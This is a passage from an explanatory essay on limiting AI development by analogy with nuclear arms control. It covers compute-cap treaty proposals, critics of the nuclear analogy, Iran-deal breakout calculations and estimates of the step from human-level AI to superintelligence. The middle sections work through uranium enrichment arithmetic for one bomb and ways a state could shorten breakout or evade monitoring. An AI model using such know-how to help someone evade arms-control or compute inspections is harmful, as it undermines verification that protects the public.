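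Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility under monitoring. Sixteen H100s could reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a small undeclared cluster could therefore break the monitoring rule fairly easily, but a banned run would be impractically slow.

The ban begins at 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, and by mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than that. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the leading systems of the time, had taken about three times as much. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure to leave room for error and because they expected better methods to make a 10²⁴ FLOP model much more capable by the time any treaty took effect.

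Scher and colleagues also want to stop before anyone has trained a dangerous model. Until then, governments only have to control training, but afterwards they would also have to control everyone who could run the model, which would take far more intrusive inspection. Scher and colleagues' precedent for setting a limit below what countries already have is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships.

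Their treaty is less strict than that comparison suggests, because people could keep using existing models. The cap of 10²³ FLOP on further training would only prevent developers from improving them much. The treaty would therefore permit roughly the level of capability developers had reached when it took effect, and each year of delay would raise that level. This is workable only while existing models are safe to run. If one of them could already do much of the work of AI research, limiting training would no longer be enough.

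The treaty's ban on research into better training methods departs sharply from the plan of 1946. Without the ban, if methods kept improving threefold a year, then in a little over four years 16 H100s would need only a week to train a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today. Eventually ordinary home computers would be enough. The 1946 consultants had an easier task because nobody could make a bomb without uranium. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* acknowledges that control would be vastly harder if atomic energy could come from clay or iron. Scher and colleagues want to ban the research so that chips remain as necessary, and as easy to track, as uranium.

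Yet *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* calls any attempt to suppress inquiry "doomed to failure", and the consultants wanted the international authority to do its own research so that it would recognise new dangers. Scher and colleagues reply that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research they would ban, few enough to monitor through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers. Their technical body would track some progress by monitoring the medium-sized training runs that remained legal, but it would have no research programme like the one the consultants proposed.

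A low training cap alone doesn't guarantee a long breakout time. Even under this treaty, AI chips would still exist, and a member country that seized its own data centres might build a superintelligence quickly. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could extend the breakout time to a decade or more. Scher and colleagues decided against this, partly so that people could keep using existing models, and rely instead on inspection and the threat of enforcement.

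### What an early stop would cost

Scher and colleagues accept that the world would give up useful AI, possibly for decades. The United States would lose its lead, companies and investors would lose money, and inspections might expose secrets. Governments could also abuse the power to centralise chips and keep track of researchers. They think the present course is more dangerous, even in the risk of abuse of power, because a controllable superintelligence could leave perhaps one to ten people with unrivalled power.

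If Webb is right about GPT-4, the economic loss might be small, since existing models would stay in use. Harm to patients would be harder to avoid, because the treaty's medical exceptions would help only where a narrow system could find the treatment.

Political support is the larger difficulty. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports it. Someone could sign the statement and still want human-level AI, so the signatures don't show support for a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments aren't ready for their treaty and suggest starting with measures to build confidence. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

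The American and Chinese governments would have to agree voluntarily to a limit well below human level. Iran refused zero enrichment under sanctions and the threat of war, and no outside power could put comparable pressure on the United States or China. Supporters of a human-level limit can argue that both governments would have to give up less under their proposal, although neither has agreed to that limit either.

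## The case that nuclear limits are the wrong model for AI

Most proposals for limiting AI, whether at human level or well below it, rely on controlling chips much as governments try to control enrichment. Some critics think the comparison misleads governments wherever they draw the line. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), American security researchers Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue that AI is useful almost everywhere and has no ingredient that governments can withhold. They add that AI's strategic value rises by degrees, whereas a country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't.

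### A technology with uses almost everywhere

Nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, and Horowitz and Kahn consider weapons by far the most important geopolitical use of splitting the atom. AI, by contrast, has uses in nearly every industry. It might help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, but so might training more physicists, and governments don't regulate physics degrees the way they regulate weapons.

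*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) adds that nuclear technology has a clear boundary between civilian and military work. A power plant can run without anyone enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing plutonium, and Klyman and Piliero claim that neither process has a peaceful purpose. In AI, the system that helps chemists design drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. They overstate the contrast, since Germany built a research reactor that uses bomb-grade uranium and France recovers plutonium from spent fuel for its power stations. Governments had to negotiate where to put the line for nuclear technology too.

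A limit on capability wouldn't require sorting good uses from bad ones. Companies could use permitted systems for any lawful purpose, but nobody could build a system above the limit, whatever it was for. If AI is useful everywhere, a low limit would give up more benefits, which is partly a reason to permit AI up to some level rather than ban more of it. But such broad usefulness also suggests that a human-level limit would be under constant pressure, because almost any business or ministry could use a more capable system, while an ordinary power station has no use for 90% enriched uranium.

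### Chips and centrifuges

Horowitz and Kahn describe nuclear controls as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that outsiders can't get elsewhere. They think this is true of enriched uranium and plutonium but not of chips. Smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of Nvidia chips to China, Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and better training methods reduce the number of chips a developer needs.

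However, it has been hard for decades to stop countries from acquiring enrichment technology. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, studied centrifuge development in twenty countries and concluded that nearly any state could build the basic 1960s design without foreign help or export-controlled materials. Fourteen countries had acquired centrifuges with a minimum of people and equipment, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). Kemp estimated that a plant enriching enough uranium for one bomb a year would fit in a school cafeteria, run on a single diesel generator and cost as little as $20 million.

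Advanced chips are much harder to make than the goods on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries. Sastry and colleagues (2024) report in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of those goods, while some steps in chip production depend on a single company. For example, only ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest patterns on chips, and developing them took decades and billions of dollars.

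China is working to end this dependence. Using older machines, its manufacturers are approaching the 5-nanometre class of chips, roughly the generation of Nvidia's H100. But *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains that these chips are larger, take longer to make and are more often faulty. A Huawei executive has confirmed that China is developing its own EUV technology, according to *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (WinFuture, 2026). *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reports that the EUV prototype had produced no chips by August, and that Chinese toolmakers were aiming to build five of the older type of machine a year, while ASML builds 130 machines.

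Horowitz and Kahn are therefore probably right that the concentration is temporary, but it could last for years. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, cite estimates that such chokepoints have a half-life of five to ten years. The figure deserves some caution, because they disclose that Anthropic's Claude wrote most of the section containing it. Taken literally, the estimates would leave between 6% and 25% of today's advantage after 20 years, the period for which *A Narrow Path* proposes preventing superintelligence. Political decisions could end the advantage sooner. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* recounts that President Trump said in December 2025 he would approve licences to export Nvidia's H200 chip. His administration tightened China's access to chips again the following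 November.

This matters most for a policy of keeping chips away from China. If China joined an agreement, inspectors could visit Chinese factories too, and would have two supply chains to watch. A cartel is also a better model for export controls than for an enrichment limit. By 2015 Iran was building its own centrifuges, so nobody could withhold them. That year's nuclear deal restricted how Iran used them and let inspectors check.

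Trained models fit the comparison less well. As Sastry and colleagues acknowledge, knowing how a bomb works has rarely been enough to build one, but anyone who obtains a model's weights can skip the expensive training. Chips also don't emit radiation that border guards could detect. Sastry and colleagues still suggest adapting some nuclear methods, such as giving each chip a unique identifier and tracking it from the factory to the data centre. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an inspection agency and a separate agreement on who may have advanced chips.

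A chip register requires only that chips be countable and hard to make, so it could work even if AI resembled nuclear technology in no other way. Setting a permitted level of AI relies much more on the nuclear comparison, because it also requires a forbidden level that people can identify and a reasonable estimate of how long it would take to reach it.

### Value that rises by degrees

Even an old and crude nuclear weapon changes how other countries treat its owner. Horowitz and Kahn think AI is more like the combustion engine, whose value depends on how well it performs. Colin Kahl, who wrote about the Iran talks in 2013, similarly denies that the AI race has a single finish line (*The Myth of the AI Race*, 2026).

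Horowitz and Kahn allow superintelligence as one possible exception, because it might give its creator a lasting lead, which would make its value all or nothing. They call this idea ambiguous and unproven, and add that AI has strategic value well before it reaches superintelligence.

This is a large concession, because superintelligence is what the proposal would ban. Enrichment is also gradual. Uranium at 20% is more useful to a bomb-maker than uranium at 4%, and only the bomb itself is all or nothing. If superintelligence would be decisive, AI development is similar, because gradual progress would lead to a decisive result. If it wouldn't be, the objection stands in full and one reason for the ban disappears, although people who fear losing control of superintelligence would still want to forbid it.

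The argument holds only for AI below the limit. Each improvement might give a country some advantage over its rivals, so both sides would have reason to build right up to the limit and to dispute small violations. Countries have less reason to push civilian enrichment that far, because raising the enrichment of fuel for ordinary power stations from 4% to 20% would not give them more electricity.

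In an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, the defence analyst Iskander Rehman argues that rivals might not recognise the threshold of superintelligence before somebody crossed it. After the Soviet Union secretly tested its first bomb in 1949, American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive samples on paper filters. Even then, some senior officials in Washington wanted more evidence before they accepted that the American monopoly had ended. Rehman doubts that superintelligence would leave any such trace. He thinks neither side would probably know when a rival's AI had begun to improve itself repeatedly, and people might accept only gradually that superintelligence existed.

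But the filters detected a bomb that had already exploded, which would be too late for an enrichment limit as well. Enrichment inspectors look for preparations. A compute cap would likewise make an oversized training run illegal whether or not it produced a superintelligence, so rivals wouldn't have to agree about what the system was. They would still have to choose the cap without knowing where the threshold for superintelligence lies, and capability is hard to measure. Rehman's point is therefore a good reason to leave a wide margin below that threshold, which may not be possible if human-level AI is permitted.

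Rehman also points out that electricity and the internet took years or decades to spread through economies. Even a very powerful AI might not change the balance of power overnight, which would give other countries some time to respond to a violation. They would have much less time if the system could immediately disable their defences.

### Freedom and the concentration of power

A specialist who advised the American government on chip export controls objects to the comparison because policing AI chips would threaten liberty. Large quantities of uranium have two main uses, bombs and electricity, so inspectors can monitor the uranium without monitoring the people who use the electricity. AI chips are general-purpose, so a government that wanted to stop only the dangerous work would have to inspect everyone else's work too. The specialist spent months looking for a technical way to identify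 risky computation while keeping other work private, and concluded that there probably isn't one. Whoever controlled the world's chips would also hold enormous power and might use it to make an authoritarian government permanent. The specialist still considers some export controls and customer checks justified.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan expect controls on AI to keep expanding. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they argue that governments trying to prevent the spread of dangerous AI would have to restrict open-weight models, then access to capable models over the internet, and perhaps the movement of researchers. Each new digital technology could require further controls, whereas nuclear controls didn't need rebuilding every few years. This worry is plausible, since the treaty that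 Scher and colleagues drafted would ban research and monitor the people able to do it.

Scott Alexander's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026) defends a less restrictive scheme against criticism. Under this scheme, "Plan A" from AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the United States and China would delay superintelligence until 2040. Chip factories, their customers and data centres would register with governments and accept inspections. Data centres that train AI would publish basic information, including the size of their training runs, and would have to prove that they run the code they claim to run. Eventually, either government could halt the chips remotely.

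Alexander compares this to American rules on medicines such as Xanax, which burden manufacturers and pharmacies without turning the country into a surveillance state. An H100 costs about $40,000, so ordinary people don't own one. Plan A estimates that somebody would have to link 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers to train one leading model, which would be almost impossible to do secretly.

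Alexander accepts that Plan A has drawbacks. It would ban the training of new open-weight models after 2030, and governments might have to tax or redesign consumer devices if production grew to about twice its current level. He answers the objection about concentration of power by arguing that an unrestricted race could leave one company or government in control of everything. Plan A would instead make companies publish their methods and spread chips among 10 to 15 companies in several countries. But he concedes that a government could adopt the controls and leave out the parts that distribute power.

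Much of this disagreement depends on how high the cap is. With a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, inspectors could concentrate on a few very large data centres. Under the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, they would have to monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which would affect many more ordinary users. A high cap therefore answers part of the liberty objection, at least until governments have to lower it because training methods have improved.

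If human-level systems are legal, inspectors also have to make sure that nobody runs so many copies, or runs them so fast, that together they become superintelligent. That means monitoring how people use AI as well as how companies train it. Proving that a data centre is running the declared code could help, but it would come close to the kind of inspection that the former adviser thinks governments can't do without invading privacy.

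### Critics who reject any agreement

Dodge and Hochberg oppose every form of AI arms control. They argue that American courts would enforce a treaty at home while the Chinese Communist Party made sure Chinese developers ignored it. They also think verification would be almost impossible, because the same model can write a legal brief and help with protein design. If they are right, a limit far below human level would fail for the same reasons, so their argument doesn't help in choosing between limits.

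They want the United States to develop AI as fast as possible and deny chips, manufacturing tools and expertise to China and its allies. Denying chips also depends on tracking hardware, and they say current enforcement has gaps. In February 2025, for example, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading suppliers about where servers containing restricted Nvidia chips would go. If governments could close such gaps well enough to hold China back, they could use some of the same records to verify a treaty. They would still need China's consent to inspect chips made and used there.

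### Rules for conduct and better defences

Horowitz and Kahn prefer bodies that set standards for widely available technologies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration. Klyman and Piliero would restrict what countries do with AI, on the model of the American-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. That agreement let both navies keep their ships but limited dangerous manoeuvres and required advance notice of some of them. They suggest that countries could similarly notify each other of AI accidents and large training runs. Washington and Beijing took a step toward this in September 2026, when they agreed to a channel for AI incidents.

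Klyman and Piliero are less opposed to nuclear precedents than their general argument suggests. They accept that controls on computing power could limit who builds the most advanced models, though they doubt anyone could stop those models from spreading afterwards. They also recommend sharing safety technology with rivals, as the United States did when it showed the Soviet Union how to lock nuclear weapons with codes.

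Kapoor and Narayanan would put most of the effort into resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. Hospitals and power grids could use AI to find their own security flaws, and companies that make synthetic DNA could screen orders more carefully. These defences would work whether an attacker used a leading model or an open-weight copy released a few months later.

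Such measures would also be useful under a human-level limit, because people could still misuse the permitted systems. But they wouldn't prevent anyone from building superintelligence. That omission is reasonable for critics who doubt that superintelligence is coming or expect AI to develop like earlier general technologies, but people who fear losing control of a superintelligent system would have no substitute for the ban.

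## How the Iran deal turned a limit on purity into a year of warning

The 2015 agreement with Iran, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, is best known for capping enrichment at 3.67%. On its own, that cap would have given other governments only two or three months' warning. American negotiators had instructions to secure a year's warning for at least a decade, as a former official of the US National Nuclear Security Administration explains in Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020), so they also had to limit Iran's centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium.

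### The limits and how long they were meant to last

The deal's technical terms are in *Nuclear-related measures*, an annex published by the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service. Most of the time limits run from Implementation Day. That was 16 January 2016, once the IAEA had confirmed that Iran had made the required changes, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Iran Deal, Then and Now* (2021). The table shows when each limit was due to end. None lasted that long, because the United States left the deal in 2018 and Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019.

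| Limit | Duration | Due to end |
|---|---|---|
| No more than 5,060 centrifuges enriching uranium, all of the first-generation IR-1 type | 10 years | January 2026 |
| Research with uranium on only four advanced models, in small numbers | 10 years | January 2026 |
| No work on other enrichment methods, such as lasers | 10 years | January 2026 |
| Enrichment to no more than 3.67% | 15 years | January 2031 |
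| No more than 300 kg of enriched uranium hexafluoride, or the equivalent in other forms | 15 years | January 2031 |
| All enrichment at one site, Natanz | 15 years | January 2031 |
| No reprocessing of spent fuel | 15 years | January 2031 |
| IAEA tracking of key centrifuge parts | 20 years | January 2036 |
| IAEA tracking of uranium ore concentrate | 25 years | January 2041 |

A ban on several kinds of bomb design work, such as simulating nuclear explosions on a computer, has no end date.

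To meet these limits, Iran removed more than 13,000 centrifuges and gave up 98% of its enriched uranium, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. It could keep the surplus machines in storage at Natanz under IAEA monitoring, but could use them only to replace ones that broke. If the stock rose above 300 kilograms, Iran had to dilute the excess to the natural level or sell it abroad in exchange for natural uranium. Some finished reactor fuel didn't count towards the 300 kilograms, because centrifuges can only use uranium as a gas. Iran also agreed not to build a plant that could turn fuel back into gas.

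A limit on the number of centrifuges means little if each one can do more work, so the IAEA and Iran had to agree on a way to measure the machines' performance. If the IR-1s improved significantly, Iran would exceed its limit even with the same 5,060 machines, according to *Uranium*, a chapter of the guide to the deal by Harvard's Belfer Center.

Iran could still develop better centrifuges, as long as it didn't build up a stock of enriched uranium by testing them. For its two most advanced models, the IR-6 and IR-8, welded pipes had to mix the enriched and depleted streams back together, so engineers could measure how well a machine separated the isotopes but couldn't draw off the enriched uranium. At the end of year eight, Iran could start making up to 200 machines of each model a year without rotors, the parts that spin. After eight and a half years it could test up to 30 machines of each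 model together, and after year ten it could make complete machines.

The deal addressed plutonium separately. Iran was building a reactor at Arak that could have produced enough plutonium for one or two bombs a year. The deal required Iran to fill the openings of the reactor's original core vessel with concrete, rebuild the reactor to a design that would make much less plutonium, and send all its spent fuel abroad.

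### The work needed for one bomb

Anyone can check the one-year figure with the formula for separative work. The physicist Paul Dirac introduced the idea in an unpublished paper in 1941, as Bernstein (2009), in *SWU for U and Me*, recounts. A year later Klaus Fuchs and Rudolf Peierls wrote a paper with a derivation that applies at any level of enrichment. If a plant turns F kilograms of feed into P kilograms of product and W kilograms of waste, the work in separative work units (SWU) is:

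SWU = P × V(x_P) + W × V(x_W) − F × V(x_F)

Each x is a share of uranium-235, and V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x)) is the value function given earlier, with the signs of both factors reversed.

The IAEA assumes that a first bomb takes 25 kilograms of uranium-235, or about 27.8 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90%. The earlier example used a round figure of 25 kilograms of uranium.

Suppose the plant starts with natural uranium at 0.711% and leaves 0.3% in the waste. The plant neither creates nor destroys uranium-235, so each kilogram of product at 90% needs (0.90 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003) = 218.2 kilograms of natural uranium and leaves 217.2 kilograms of waste. The value of a kilogram is 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the waste and 4.869 for the feed. The work per kilogram of product is therefore:

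1.758 + (217.2 × 5.771) − (218.2 × 4.869) ≈ 193 SWU

A whole bomb takes about 5,360 SWU and about six tonnes of natural uranium.

Most of that work comes early, as with the reactor fuel described above. By the time the uranium reaches 3.67%, the plant has done about 73% of the work. This assumes that the second stage, from 3.67% to 90%, leaves waste at the natural level, which the plant can reuse as feed. If the second stage strips its waste down to 0.3%, the plant has done only 64% of the work by that point. The total is 5,360 SWU either way, but the first method needs 838 kilograms of uranium at 3.67% and the second only 739.

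Henderson (2016) writes in *The Half-Life of the JCPOA* that nearly 75% of the work is complete at 3.67% enrichment, while other critics of the deal say two-thirds.

Iran's permitted stock would have saved much less work than that, because it was too small for a bomb. Uranium makes up about 68% of the weight of uranium hexafluoride, so 300 kilograms of the gas contained about 203 kilograms of uranium, about a quarter of the amount needed for one bomb. Making those 203 kilograms from natural uranium takes about 945 SWU, so Iran would still have needed about 4,415 SWU more.

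The time this takes depends on how fast the machines enrich. Before the deal, Iran's IR-1s each averaged between 0.75 and 1 SWU a year, according to the Washington Institute. At 0.9 SWU each, 5,060 machines would do about 4,550 SWU a year and finish the remaining work in 11.6 months. If they had to start from natural uranium, they would take just over 14 months. Machine performance matters about as much as the stock, since with the stock the work would take ten and a half months at 1 SWU per machine and 14 months at 0.75.

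This simplified calculation assumes that the machines never break down, that Iran has plenty of natural uranium, and that engineers can rearrange the cascades immediately without losing efficiency. But its result is close to the American government's estimate of 12 months, which the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* also traces to 5,060 machines and 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium.

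### Why the year depended on three limits

Iran's position just before the deal shows that a purity limit alone could do little. Under an interim agreement, Iran had already stopped enriching to 20%, and all its enriched uranium gas was at 3.67% or below. Yet its estimated breakout time was still two to three months, because it had about 7.6 tonnes of that gas and about 19,500 installed centrifuges. The final deal kept the same level of purity and extended the breakout time to a year by reducing the amount of gas and the number of centrifuges.

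The former official in Defense One describes purity, stock and machines as sliders. If one goes up, negotiators can keep the breakout time the same by lowering another. For example, a 12-month breakout time would allow about 5,950 IR-1 centrifuges if Iran had no enriched uranium, but only about 2,130 if it already had the 739 kilograms of uranium enriched to 3.67% needed for a bomb.

The next table shows what happens if one limit is relaxed and the other two stay in place. All but the last row assume waste at 0.3%, and every machine does 0.9 SWU a year.

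| Change to the deal | Work left for one bomb | Time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,415 SWU | 11.6 months |
| Iran may hold 739 kg or more of uranium at 3.67% | 1,920 SWU | 5 months |
| Iran may run 19,000 IR-1 centrifuges | 4,415 SWU | 3 months |
| Iran may enrich its 300 kg of gas to 20% | 510 SWU | 6 weeks |
| Iran may enrich its 300 kg of gas to 60% | 62 SWU | 5 days |

The purity limit matters most in this comparison, but only because the other limits are already in place. The last row assumes that the operator leaves 20% uranium-235 in the waste, which uses about 49 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. Reducing the uranium-235 in the waste to 0.3% would save about seven kilograms but double the work to about 126 SWU. Someone in a hurry with plenty of material would probably accept the richer waste.

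Other estimates of the enrichment work needed starting from 60% uranium are similarly small. Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* gives 480 to 768 SWU for five to eight bombs, or 96 SWU each. Its figures imply about 34 kilograms of 60% uranium per bomb, which contains about 20 kilograms of uranium-235, less than the IAEA assumes a bomb needs.

A limit on the capability of permitted AI systems would correspond only to the purity limit. Breakout time would also depend on how many chips a violator had and how much useful work had gone into its existing models. Aguirre's two compute caps and the September 2026 proposal's trade-off between capability and chips both reflect this.

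The nuclear negotiators, however, could calculate the enrichment work needed for a bomb from a formula physicists had known since the 1940s, and they knew from years of inspections how fast Iran's centrifuges ran. Nobody has a formula for the computation needed to get from a permitted AI system to superintelligence, so regulators could count the chips and still not know whether they had a year of warning.

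### The dispute over the estimate

In June 2015, shortly before the deal, Alan Kuperman of the University of Texas argued in the *New York Times* that the real breakout time would be about three months. In the Belfer Center's *Iran Op-Ed's Fatal Flaw*, Graham Allison and Gary Samore attacked his article, saying it confused the public debate. In a reply published by the Belfer Center, Kuperman agreed that the government's assumptions implied a breakout time of about a year, but he disputed the assumptions that Iran would use only about 5,000 centrifuges, start with no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, and need the IAEA's full quantity for a bomb.

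The warning time depends heavily on how much uranium a bomb needs. In *Another Dirac* (2010), Bernstein writes that an implosion bomb needs about 20 kilograms. If that means 20 kilograms of uranium at 90%, the total work falls to about 3,860 SWU. The existing stock still saves 945 of these, so the permitted machines would need less than eight months. But Iran had never built a bomb, and the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020) argues that it would probably need the full IAEA quantity or more, because manufacturing would waste some material.

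The stored centrifuges were another weakness. Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, calculated that Iran could cut the breakout time to seven or eight months, including installation, by reinstalling 5,000 IR-1s and adding 1,000 of the more advanced IR-2m machines (*Ex-IAEA official to 'Post': Iran cutting nuclear breakout time by two months*, The Jerusalem Post). He thought the breakout time would be less than six months if Iran reinstalled all of its IR-1s. FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) complained that American negotiators weren't demanding inspections strict enough to show that Iran had no undeclared centrifuges.

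This problem would have been worse if the parties had revived the deal later. By 2022 Iran had built many advanced centrifuges, and JINSA's *Iran's Short Breakout Time Under JCPOA 2.0* (2022) warned that the original terms would let Iran store them and quickly return them to use. Two countries with the same permitted plant could have quite different breakout times, depending on what they kept in storage.

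Iran could also have saved time by leaving more uranium-235 in the waste. Waste usually contains 0.3 to 0.4% uranium-235, according to the Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout*. At 0.4%, the breakout time in the worked example falls from 11.6 months to about 10.5, although the plant needs roughly a third more natural uranium.

The official estimate of Iran's breakout time could have been wrong in either direction. Iran had never made weapons-grade uranium and might have met unexpected problems, so *Uranium* doubts that Iran could have been confident of any precise breakout time. The same chapter says the estimate assumed Iran's existing arrangement of cascades at Natanz, which was not the best one for making bomb material. It reports that outside experts thought Iran could shorten the time by a few months or more by rearranging the cascades, improving the machines, exceeding the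 stock limit and reinstalling stored centrifuges.

Kuperman's three-month estimate therefore seems possible only if several things go Iran's way at once. For example, 11,000 working IR-1s could enrich enough uranium for a 20-kilogram bomb in about three and a half months, but only if all the machines ran from the first day. The one-year estimate is reasonable for a country that starts from the permitted plant and stock, but less reliable for one that has prepared to break the limits.

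### Why the year would have shrunk

Even by the official estimate, the breakout time would stay at a full year for only the first decade. After that, Iran could start to replace its IR-1s with machines three to five times as powerful. The limits on purity and stock were to continue until 2031, but they couldn't keep the breakout time at a year once the machines improved.

The schedule for this change was in an Iranian enrichment plan that the parties kept secret but the Associated Press later obtained. After studying the plan, the Institute for Science and International Security (2016) estimated that the breakout time would fall to four months by year 13, instead of the six it had previously expected. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* had made the more optimistic claim that limits on advanced machines in years 11 to 13 would keep Iran's overall enrichment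 capacity the same.

The institute's figure fits the arithmetic better. According to *Uranium*, Iran planned to replace all its working IR-1s before year 14 with a few thousand stronger machines, either IR-2ms or IR-4s. At 4 SWU a year each, 3,000 of these would make enough material for a bomb in less than four and a half months, even with the stock still limited to 300 kilograms at 3.67%.

The Belfer Center guide includes differing estimates of the breakout time in year 15. Some contributors expected two to three months, about the same as before the deal, while others thought a few weeks was possible if Iran perfected its most advanced machines. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center, Iran would need about 13 times the capacity of its permitted IR-1s for a four-week breakout time. That would be some 66,000 IR-1s, or perhaps 14,000 machines at 4 SWU each. Iran could reach four weeks with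 far fewer machines once the limits on purity and stock ended as well. The Iran Primer's *Iran's Nuclear Program* predicted that the breakout time would fall to days or weeks after year 15 if Iran expanded as planned.

In *Parsing the Iran Deal* (2015), Perkovich, Hibbs and two colleagues thought the deal an important achievement despite these dates. They noted that Iran would afterwards be treated like any other member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons. The deal would have given other countries a long warning time for ten years, and that time would then have shortened over several more.

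### What breakout time leaves out

Breakout time covers only producing enough nuclear material for a bomb. Iran would still have to turn the enriched uranium gas into metal, shape the metal into a core, build the explosives and other parts around it, and fit the weapon to a missile or another delivery system. Former American officials have said this could take about a year, according to the Arms Control Association. An Israeli assessment leaked in 2020 estimated that Iran would need six months to produce enough material and about two years in total to have a bomb.

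Other governments might not be able to use all of that extra time. Enrichment happens in large plants that inspectors know about, but engineers can shape metal and test explosives in much smaller buildings. They could also do some of this work while enrichment was still going on. The former official in Defense One calls the material "the long pole in the tent", meaning the slowest part of the job, and considers it the part most worth watching.

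The calculation also assumes that Iran uses its declared plants, where inspectors would quickly notice an attempt to build a bomb. According to *Understanding Breakout Calculations*, American intelligence agencies thought Iran would be more likely to build a bomb at secret sites, a route some specialists call "sneak-out". Starting from nothing at a secret site would take much longer, but other countries might not know it was happening.

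A secret plant with good centrifuges wouldn't need to be very large. Heinonen estimates that each IR-2m can do 4 to 5 SWU a year, so about 1,000 of them could do as much work as all 5,060 permitted IR-1s. Starting from natural uranium, they could make enough material for a bomb in a little over a year. This is why the deal had the IAEA track centrifuge parts for 20 years and uranium ore concentrate for 25, well after the limit on purity was due to end. The tracking was meant to make it harder for Iran to equip and supply a secret plant.

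The focus on a single bomb makes the threat look closer than it probably is. The Arms Control Association thinks it highly improbable that Iran would risk sanctions and war for one untested weapon. The first bomb would use up the stock, so the permitted plant would need more than another year for a second. Under the same assumptions as before, two bombs would take almost 26 months.

Breakout time also doesn't measure a government's intentions. By June 2020, after Iran had begun to exceed the limits, estimates of its breakout time had fallen to between three and six months. Yet that month the State Department reported that Iran wasn't working on the key steps needed to design and build a weapon.

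A year of warning is useful only if other countries act in time. Under the deal, a complaint could spend 15 days with a joint commission and another 15 with foreign ministers. If that failed, United Nations sanctions would return 30 days after a complaint to the Security Council, unless the council voted otherwise. This process alone could take about two months. *The Iran Time Bomb*, an opinion article critical of the deal published by Derasat, a Bahraini research institute, pointed out that sanctions would then need more time to hurt Iran's economy. The United States could use force sooner, but the article said it had never done so in response to a violation of an arms control agreement.

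They also expected Iran to cheat in small steps. Under the worked example's assumptions, Iran could have cut its breakout time from almost a year to five months just by letting its stock of 3.67% uranium grow from 203 to 739 kilograms. Each extra kilogram would have looked like a minor violation, and Iran would never have exceeded the purity limit.

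## How long the step from human-level AI to superintelligence would take

The AI equivalent of Iran's breakout time is the time a violator would need to turn a permitted human-level system into superintelligence. Estimates range from months to many years, mainly because people disagree about how much of the work the human-level system could do itself.

### How AI speeds up AI research

AI companies already use AI agents to write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in its *Technical primer* (2026). People still set priorities and decide which results to pursue. More capable systems can do more of the research, which produces still more capable systems. If this loop ran without people, it would be full recursive self-improvement.

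Suppose getting from human level to superintelligence takes a hundredfold gain in efficiency, so that one chip can do what a hundred did before. If better methods triple efficiency each year, the gain takes ln 100 / ln 3, or about 4.2 years. If AI makes research five times faster, the same gain takes about ten months.

All three inputs are guesses to some degree. The threefold rate is estimated from past models and may not continue. The fivefold speedup is an assumption about systems that don't exist yet. The hundredfold gap is the least certain, because nobody knows how much more efficient methods would have to become to reach superintelligence, or whether efficiency alone would be enough.

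The speedup also wouldn't stay at five. Each gain in efficiency lets a developer run more AI researchers on the same chips, but researchers find the easy improvements first, so each further gain takes more work. Forecasters often describe this balance with a number, r, which is how many times efficiency doubles when total research doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but twice as many AI researchers are available to do it, so it takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long. Progress keeps getting faster if r is above 1 and gradually slows if r is below 1.

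| Assumption about research | r | Time for a hundredfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | – | 4.2 years |
| Five times as fast throughout | 1 | 10 months |
| Five times as fast at first, then each doubling takes 20% longer than the last | 0.8 | 18 months |
| Five times as fast at first, then each doubling takes 30% less time than the last | 2 | 4.6 months |

The value of r also determines how much the size of the gap matters. If superintelligence required a ten-thousandfold gain, the time in the last row would rise only to about five months, because the later doublings would be very quick, while the time in the row above it would rise to six and a half years.

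### Two forecasts of the step

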